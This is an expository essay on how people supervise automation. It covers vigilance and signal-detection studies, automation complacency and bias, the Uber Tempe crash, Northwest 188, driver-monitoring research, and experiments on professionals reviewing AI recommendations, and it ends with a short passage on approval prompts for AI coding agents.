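People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the others. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. Klein and Feltmate report that hits and false alarms both increased as larger discs became more common, which suggests that people became more willing to report them.

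Searching a cluttered picture gives a similar result. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, which caused some of the misses.

Becoming more cautious when signals are rare can be reasonable. If a fault is unlikely, a faint sign of one is probably a false alarm. When misses and false alarms are equally costly, the criterion that minimises mistakes is

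criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′,

where p is the share of cases with a fault. The criterion is measured in standard deviations from the average harmless case. The table applies the formula to a watcher with a d′ of 2.5.

| Cases with a fault | Best criterion | Faults missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 3.09 | 72% | 0.1% |

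The watcher is equally good at recognising faults in all three rows. Yet a watcher who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 72% of faults in the row where they are rarest. This is a poor policy if a miss could cause a crash. When 1% of cases have a fault and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion goes back to 1.25, but the watcher then raises false alarms in 11% of harmless cases, or about 12 for every fault caught.

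Making a machine more reliable makes its faults rarer, so its supervisor will probably miss a larger share of them. For example, in 1,000 cases with a fault rate of 10%, a supervisor might miss about 36 of the 100 faults. At a fault rate of 1%, the supervisor might miss about seven of 10. Fewer faults get through in total, but the supervisor contributes much less to safety. A company that assumed the supervisor would still catch 64% of faults would overestimate its protection.

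Showing operators more faults could make them more alert to real ones. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Bainbridge also cites a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants. A nurse who doesn't look at an infusion pump for two hours because it has always worked may be complacent. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or assuming all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking the evidence. Nurses show this bias if they see that a patient is dangerously drowsy but leave the dose alone because the pump's display shows it is correct.

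A missed fault doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Checking a machine takes time, and if the machine hardly ever fails, that time may be better spent on something else. To judge complacency, one has to know how often the operator should have checked, given the failure rate and how serious a miss would be, and few real workplaces have such a standard. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) gives the example of operators whose systems fail once every 10 million hours. These operators tend to underestimate the possibility of failure, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to check as though failure were likely.

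Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so even though their instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

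Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak if the person doesn't look at evidence that contradicts the machine, and strong if the person sees it but follows the machine anyway. Weak bias is close to complacency, since in both cases the person fails to check. The distinction is useful because removing distractions could give people more time to check, but it would do less for someone who has already seen the evidence and trusts the machine over it.

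Researchers disagree about how much trust explains errors in supervising automation. Skitka and colleagues thought people mainly use the machine's advice as a shortcut to save effort. In their work, believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when the contradictory information was easy to see, but predicted it less strongly when people had to look for that information. Parasuraman and Manzey treated both complacency and bias as results of excessive trust. These explanations may apply to different situations, because a person who hasn't looked at the contradictory information can't have chosen the machine's advice over it.

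### The 1993 complacency experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice when automation fails. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer during four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target aligned by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants had to catch.

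Reliability was the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the automation's failures than those with variable reliability.

The researchers interpreted this as complacency. People whose automation behaved consistently presumably learned to leave it alone and attend to the other tasks, while those with variable automation were regularly reminded that it could get worse. The contrast was between constant and variable reliability, not simply between good and bad automation, so people may also stop paying attention to a machine that is consistently mediocre.

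When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks. Participants could evidently recognise the malfunctions, so a better display of the gauges might have helped less than removing the other tasks.

The single-task result seems to contradict research on the vigilance decrement, because people watched for half an hour at a time without becoming inefficient. This is possibly because malfunctions were much more common than in a real cockpit. An experiment needs several failures per session to measure detection, and those failures also give people a reason to keep watching. The results therefore show little about someone who has watched a faultless machine for six months.

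Other research shows that removing side tasks doesn't always prevent overreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's help. These tasks require difficult judgements, so a person can concentrate fully on a scan and still accept the computer's wrong answer.

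### How much the machine does

The 1993 experiments varied the automation's reliability, but designers also decide how much of a job to automate. A machine might highlight important readings, diagnose a problem, recommend an action or carry it out. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* to find out how the amount of automation affects people.

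More automation improved performance while the machine worked, and it tended to reduce workload. But people with more automation performed worse when it failed and knew less about what was happening. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. This supports Bainbridge's argument that the benefits of automation in normal operation come with drawbacks in an emergency. It also suggests that supervisors are better prepared when automation only analyses information than when it also selects the action.

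The result depends partly on the kind of work studied. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same trade-off in a realistic simulator of nuclear plant control. Trained operators who know the process well may keep track of it better than people who learn a laboratory task in an afternoon. The 2014 results are therefore a reasonable warning for designers, but not a rule for every workplace.

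### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied monitoring in 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew in a realistic simulator and, while monitoring, had to call out as the aircraft approached assigned altitudes. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. The sterile cockpit rule applied throughout, so there was no idle conversation.

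The pilots missed 25% of altitude calls (35 of 142). When they were only monitoring, they made 82% of the calls (93 of 113). When they were also talking to a controller or the other pilot, or operating the aircraft's systems, they made 42% (11 of 26). These activities were part of the job, so banning non-essential activity would not have prevented them.

Monitoring performance did not measurably decline over time, but each period of monitoring lasted only about 16.5 minutes and other duties kept interrupting it. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36% of the checks overall, 43% when they were only monitoring and about 10% when they were busy with something else. The rate was already high at the start of each flight, so they weren't gradually tiring. Casner and Schooler suggest this is because experienced pilots already know how seldom the job needs their attention.

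Pilots did not always miss calls when their minds wandered. The table shows how many calls they made before checks in which they reported thinking about the flight or about something else.

| Phase | Thinking about the flight | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, with few breaks between calls | 53 of 58 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach, with more breaks between calls | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

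During the approach, pilots mostly let their minds wander after making a call, while they waited for the controller to assign a new altitude. During the arrival they had fewer such waits, and their minds wandered anyway. This suggests people can partly choose safe moments to stop concentrating, if the work provides them. The groups are small, though, and because the checks came after the calls, they can't show exactly what a pilot was thinking when a call was due.

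The pilots' assigned role also seemed to matter. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watched the aircraft fly itself. Yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21% of checks when assigned to fly and 41% when assigned to monitor. Feeling responsible for the controls may have kept them more involved, even though they had about as much free time in both roles.

Twelve of the 35 missed calls had no link to other duties or reported mind-wandering. The study also can't show that other duties caused all the misses that occurred alongside them, because busy moments may have been harder in other ways. But the gap between 82% and 42% is large, and it fits the 1993 finding that people monitor less well when they have other tasks.

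### Does banning side activity help a monitor?

If everything the pilots did besides monitoring could have waited, the calls due while they were busy would presumably have had the same 82% success rate as the others. The pilots would have missed about 25 calls instead of 35, which is a useful reduction, but they would still have been unreliable monitors, with a miss rate of about 18%.

The benefit would be smaller if having nothing else to do made their minds wander more. If s is the share of signals that arrive during side activity, then

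detection without a ban = (1 − s) × 82% + s × 42%.

For these pilots, s was 19%, so detection without a ban would be about 75%. A ban would therefore help unless boredom reduced detection during undisturbed monitoring from 82% to below 75%. If only 5% of signals arrived during side activity, detection without a ban would be 80%, and a fall of just over two percentage points from boredom would cancel the benefit. A ban is easiest to justify where side activity is common and the watch is too short for boredom to develop.

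Some experiments suggest that a light second task can keep people alert. Ariga and Lleras (2011) asked people to remember some digits during a long visual task. Detection fell steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who also recalled them occasionally during the task. Ariga and Lleras concluded that briefly switching to another goal stops the main goal from fading. This is consistent with Mackworth's telephone call and the 30-second interruptions of the clock test.

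These results can be reconciled with the 1993 experiments because the second tasks were very different. Recalling digits takes a moment and does not require people to look away for long. Keeping a target aligned by hand needs constant attention to another part of the screen, so every glance at the automation takes attention away from the manual task, and people have little reason to look when the automation seems dependable. The pilots' duties were brief, but the pilots couldn't always choose when to do them, and about a fifth of the altitude calls were due while they were busy.

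The kind of signal also matters. A warning light that stays on until somebody responds is still on after a short conversation, but a double step of a pointer lasts only an instant, so an observer who looks away at that moment will miss it. Altitude calls fall in between, since the altimeter remains visible but the call is useful only as the aircraft nears the altitude. The pilot also has to remember to make the call, and talking to a controller can disrupt that memory even if the altimeter is in full view.

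The length of the watch may be the most important difference. During a critical period of a few minutes, such as a landing, the vigilance decrement has little time to develop, and there is a good case for removing other tasks. On a watch of several hours with hardly any signals, banning all other activities would recreate the conditions of the clock test. People might obey the ban but think about something else, as the pilots did. Having another person take over at intervals could then do more good than the ban.

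People left to choose their own side activity may not keep it light. In *Adaptive automation* (2018), a driving simulator experiment, participants with a backup system looked away from the road more than those who drove manually, and scored higher on a visual side task (a median of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5). They were using the backup to do more of the side task, which is sensible only if the backup can handle whatever they miss. Earlier findings on pilots' use of free time were also discouraging. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) note that flight instructors hope pilots will use the time that automation saves to think ahead, but that pilots in several experiments could not answer basic questions about their situation.

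None of these experiments randomly assigned supervisors to a ban on voluntary side activity during a long, realistic watch. The argument for a ban during short critical periods therefore relies on evidence that demanding tasks impair monitoring. Evidence against a ban during long watches comes mostly from laboratory tasks that are duller than most jobs.

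## People supervising automated cars and aircraft

Accident reports and recordings of everyday driving show how people supervise machines that rarely fail, a situation that is hard to reproduce in experiments. In two of the best-documented cases, the employer had banned the side activity, but the person supervising the machine did it anyway.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

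The employee's job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no activity at that time.

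The system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car came out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact. The time such a driver had left to start braking is

time to react = (distance − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v,

where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 44 mph, with the hardest braking the road allowed (0.92 g), the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves 2.7 seconds. The NTSB's figure is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the distance. Either would probably have been enough for somebody who was watching. One second before the impact, the car was roughly 60 feet away and needed about 60 feet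 to stop, so the operator would have had to brake the instant she looked up.

Uber's engineers had made the car depend heavily on the operator. When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. It also would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

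### Why the phone ban failed

Uber's operators learned in their first week of training that using a phone while operating a car was banned and could get them fired. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

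Uber recorded the violations but not how many checks it had made, so nobody can work out how common phone use was. The company had 254 operators in Tempe alone. A count of 18 would suggest a small problem if managers had reviewed nearly everyone's footage, but a very large one if they had reviewed only 30 people's. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the footage of the operator in the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

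In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, although other developers, such as GM's Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed an operator watching a television show. The second employee had also recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator now had to record them herself on a tablet, so her job required her to look away from the road occasionally, even though Uber had banned another visual distraction.

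The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had presumably seen the car handle it well. But the show was already playing when the trip began, and the report can't establish whether she trusted the car too much or was simply bored. Better information about the system's weaknesses might help an operator who trusts it too much, but it wouldn't relieve boredom.

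When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes address the weakness of the old ban, under which an operator who broke it would probably not get caught. Uber also improved the software and limited the cars to 25 mph, so even a perfect safety record afterwards would not show how much the camera had contributed.

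### Northwest 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 flying from San Diego to Minneapolis was out of radio contact for about 1 hour 17 minutes and overflew its destination before landing safely. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the episode to an unfinished change of radio frequency, which required turning a dial and then pressing a button. The first officer read the new frequency back to the controller correctly and probably dialled it, but never pressed the button. At about that time, the captain had left for the lavatory, a flight attendant was in the cockpit and dinner had arrived. In laboratory studies, an interruption just before the last step of a procedure commonly causes people to forget that step. The captain, who might have noticed the omission, was also absent.

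When the captain came back, the pilots began discussing a new system for choosing their schedules, and both opened their laptops. The captain later estimated that the conversation lasted about 15 minutes. During the silence, the airline sent eight text messages, which flashed on a screen but made no sound, and the aircraft's displays showed at least nine messages about its position as it neared Minneapolis. The pilots noticed none of them. They said they realised something was wrong only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would arrive. A strict ban on calls to the cockpit would have delayed that discovery.

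Air traffic controllers were slow to notice too. They took almost 30 minutes to identify the flight as out of contact, although under their handbook they should treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five. Controllers said they lost contact with flights several times a shift and usually got them back quickly. The NTSB thought this had probably made them complacent.

The airline already prohibited portable electronic devices in the cockpit. The sterile cockpit rule did not apply because the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Congress responded in 2012 by banning personal use of laptops and wireless devices, and the FAA added the ban to its regulations two years later.

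### Crosswords, tablets and altitude

The FAA's *Prohibition on Personal Use of Electronic Devices on the Flight Deck* (2014) reports that the pilots' union and many individual pilots opposed the ban. Several pilots wrote that newspapers, books and crosswords had kept crews alert on long flights for decades, and that tablets had merely replaced paper. Another wanted to go much further than the ban and extend the whole sterile cockpit rule to cruise.

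The FAA agreed that mental activity helps keep pilots alert in cruise, but argued that some displays capture attention more strongly than others. It cited a study in which realistic three-dimensional displays drew pilots' attention away from other things. But those displays presented flight information, so the study is weak evidence about e-books. The resulting rule lets pilots do a crossword in cruise on paper but not on a tablet. The distinction is crude, but inspectors can enforce it more easily than a ban on becoming too absorbed.

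The rule also doesn't address the pilots' conversation in the Northwest case. As of August 2026, *Flight crewmember duties* in the eCFR, the US government's online code, still defines critical phases by altitude and bans personal devices during all flight time. Two pilots may therefore still spend an hour in cruise discussing their schedules if they don't use their laptops. The code exempts "employment-related communications", which might seem to cover schedules, but only under procedures that the FAA has approved. The device ban applies only to airlines. In 2011 a medical helicopter ran out of fuel and crashed in Missouri, killing four people, after its pilot had been texting before and during the flight. The FAA left such operators for a possible later rule.

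Northwest 188 is often treated as proof that an altitude limit is too narrow, but it also shows why the limit makes sense. The crew neglected the aircraft for over an hour and nobody was hurt. At 3,000 feet, a minute of neglect might have been fatal. Altitude is a fair guide to how quickly a lapse becomes dangerous, but it doesn't predict well when a lapse is likely. Boredom is worse in cruise, and a missed step is more likely to go unnoticed for a long time.

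A critical period could instead begin with an event. Pilots could suspend other activity from when a controller assigns a new frequency until they have spoken to the next controller, and again before the planned start of the descent. This would have covered the original error at Northwest while leaving most of the cruise free for conversation. It wouldn't help with failures that occur without warning, for which an audible alert would help more than keeping the cockpit quiet.

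### Who has to notice the failure

A hazard can appear within seconds at any point of a car journey, so driving has no equivalent of the cruise phase of a flight. Rules on side activity instead depend on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car does not need a driver to take over while it stays within its limits, such as a mapped area.

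At Level 2 the driver has to notice when the system fails, and cannot do this reliably while watching a film. At Level 3 the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and warn the driver, so the law can permit some side activity if the driver can resume driving in time. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

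This arrangement is safe only if the car can detect when it needs help. The Tempe car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a warning to have been useful. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its unfinished system needed constant supervision, as a Level 2 system does. A manufacturer's target level is therefore a bad guide to what the person in the seat can safely do.

### A month with a partly automated car

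Drivers of Level 2 cars tend to do more side activities as they get used to the system. In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 people in the Boston area each drove a Volvo for four weeks and could use its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, as they liked. The researchers used video to measure how often drivers did things that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. They divided the drivers into three groups because dealers updated the software twice during the study. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on these activities.

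| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Second group (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Third group (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At the start, the first two groups were less busy when driving with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. Later they were busier with it than without it. The third group was busy for about a third of the time from the beginning.

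Some of these percentages come from very little driving. The second group used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming and doing similar tasks. It was also the only group whose overall difference from manual driving was statistically significant in those weeks. Reagan, quoted in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, concluded that the technology "was linked to more distraction for all three" groups, but the overall gap for the first group was two percentage points.

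Relative figures can also mislead about hands-free driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that, in an earlier analysis of the first group, drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as without it. In the later analysis, they had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, compared with 0.6% without it. The second group hardly ever took both hands off the wheel.

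The differences between the groups may come from the software, the drivers or their training. The researchers' training emphasised the system's limits for the first two groups and its benefits for the third. The third group also drove more than twice as much as either of the others. Drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, so they may have used it mainly on easy stretches, where they would have felt free to eat or do other things even without it.

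### Reminders to pay attention

Most Level 2 cars try to detect when a driver has stopped supervising. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 first-time users of partly automated cars, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's system, Autopilot, inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light for up to about 15 seconds, then added sounds. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

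| | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned how long they could do something else and still respond before the reminders became unpleasant, but they did not learn to watch the road. Around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended.

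The sensor was a poor measure of attention. Where the video was clear enough to tell, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of silent reminders. Drivers could also stop a reminder without looking up, by nudging the wheel with a hand or knee. Silent reminders drew many drivers' eyes to the screen where they appeared, so the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before a reminder to 56% during it.

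One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Lockouts may therefore be most useful against a few persistent offenders and do little about the short lapses that other drivers learned to fit between reminders. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders should start sooner and escalate faster, especially for drivers who keep setting them off. They did not test this change, which could produce even more reminders for people who already have a hand on the wheel.

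A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention. The Teslas in the study had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor drivers. Drivers seem willing to accept such cameras. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners of cars with one said they used it most or all of the time. The survey did not measure crashes. A camera also can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it, and airline pilots in a simulator often had unrelated thoughts while monitoring.

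Automation could also leave the driver something to do. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Survey answers don't always match behavior, but the idea fits the finding that pilots' minds wandered less when they were assigned to fly.

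### How long it takes to take over

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, put down whatever they are holding, look at the road, understand the situation and act. In the Tesla study, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder began. At 62 mph, a car travels about 236 feet in that time. In Tempe, an attentive driver had 2.7 seconds after the curve, and a 2.6-second delay would have used up almost all of it.

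The comparison is rough, since Tesla's reminders were not emergencies and drivers had no reason to hurry. But touching the wheel is the easiest part of a takeover, and a driver who has touched it may still not know what is ahead. The standard deviation was 2.2 seconds, so some drivers took much longer than average, and designers have to allow for them.

Side activity made a slow response more likely. For every additional ten percentage points of time a driver spent on activities unrelated to driving, the odds that a reminder would escalate rose by 9% (95% confidence interval 2% to 17%). If that rate held across the whole range, a driver who did such activities the whole time would have about 2.4 times the odds of one who did none. The activities included phone calls, talking to passengers and handheld tasks, so the figure probably understates the effect of holding a phone.

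The Volvo study measured how long handheld tasks lasted. In the first group, drivers manipulated a phone for an average of 33 to 38 seconds at a time with Pilot Assist and 7 to 16 seconds without it. In the second group, the spells were shorter with Pilot Assist than without it, but there were few of them in either group. A car at motorway speed travels more than half a mile in 33 seconds, so the length of each spell matters as well as the total time spent on a phone. A driver who looks up every few seconds is far more likely to see a hazard in time.

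Robotaxis move the supervisor further away. Tesla began its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo's driverless cars can instead request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. If the car reliably requests help, a remote worker doesn't have to watch continuously for failures, but the worker won't have seen what led up to the problem. The worker may also be busy with another car. In a hypothetical example, one person serves 40 cars, and each car needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, at a random time. The worker is occupied for 20 minutes in every hour, so about a third of requests have to wait. Waiting does no harm if the car has stopped somewhere safe, but it would be unacceptable if the car needed the answer to avoid a collision.

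### Crashes out of how many miles?

More side activity should cause more crashes unless the automation prevents enough of them to compensate. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence from crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for several years, so newer systems may do better or worse. The lack of a clear benefit also isn't evidence of harm, because better lane keeping could offset the effect of extra distraction.

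The National Transportation Safety Board listed driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two Tesla crashes, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the other in Culver City, California, in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ended its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' engagement had been too weak for a system that people could use so freely, and it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings through a software update. The agency then opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

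Thirteen fatal crashes are enough to justify asking for better safeguards, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles people drove with the system on. The manufacturer knows that number, but outsiders mostly don't. Even with it, a comparison with manual driving can mislead, because drivers use these systems mainly on motorways, which have the lowest rates of fatal crashes.

Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, with or without automation. If 90% of automated miles but only a third of manual miles are on motorways, the rates will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with automation and 3.0 without it. A manufacturer could then truthfully report 57% fewer crashes per mile for a system that prevented none. To rule this out, it would have to publish crashes and miles separately for each type of road, and count crashes that happened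 just after the driver took over.

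## People reviewing AI output and approving AI agents' actions

Someone who reviews an AI system's work often has to judge whether something is wrong from only a score, a recommendation or a line of code, whereas the driver of a partly automated car can see the road. In some jobs the system gives advice and a person makes the decision, as when a bank employee sees a recommendation about a loan. In others an AI agent does the work, and a person approves or refuses its actions or checks the result.

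### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a profitable loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind, which took gender and nationality into account, strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality.

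In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair system, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice graded each applicant and broke the grade down by characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

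The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, so having a person make the final choice did not prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. When one applicant's grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Both findings can hold because even a weak influence on each of 5,724 choices can reverse the average preference,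 so people who ignore most of a system's advice can still pass on its bias.

The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of oversight because nobody asked the professionals to prevent discrimination, and following the biased system paid well. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough. That seems right for people with these instructions and incentives, but reviewers whose job was to look for discrimination might do better.

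### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

It is easier to tell whether a reviewer has caught an error when the right answer is beyond dispute. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting: 8 for four correct answers, or 2 for one. The researchers randomly varied whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers calculated

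gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged therefore had a gap of 3.

| | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, county and experience. Without adjustment, the averages differed by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

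Whether teachers thought a mark came from a colleague or an AI system explains only a small part of their failure to correct it fully. When the mark was too harsh, they removed on average about 54% of the three-point error if they thought a colleague had given it, and 47% if they thought an AI system had. They removed even less of the error when the mark was too lenient, whichever source they thought it came from. Seeing a mark first evidently shifted teachers' own marks towards it, even though they could find the right one by counting to five.

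Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI system. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark.

The label's effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the experiment supports this claim only weakly. Each teacher also marked just one exercise, with no time pressure and an unusually clear answer. In real marking, ambiguity might make teachers either rely more on the AI or trust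 their own judgement more.

Experts can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is a mistake when both rest partly on the same image. Advice to trust AI less might have helped the teachers with harsh marks, but it would have worsened the radiologists' performance.

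### How an approval prompt interrupts

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are operations such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. The program that runs the agent can hold a call until a person responds to an approval prompt. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, required approval by default before running commands or changing files. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or turn off future prompts for that kind of action.

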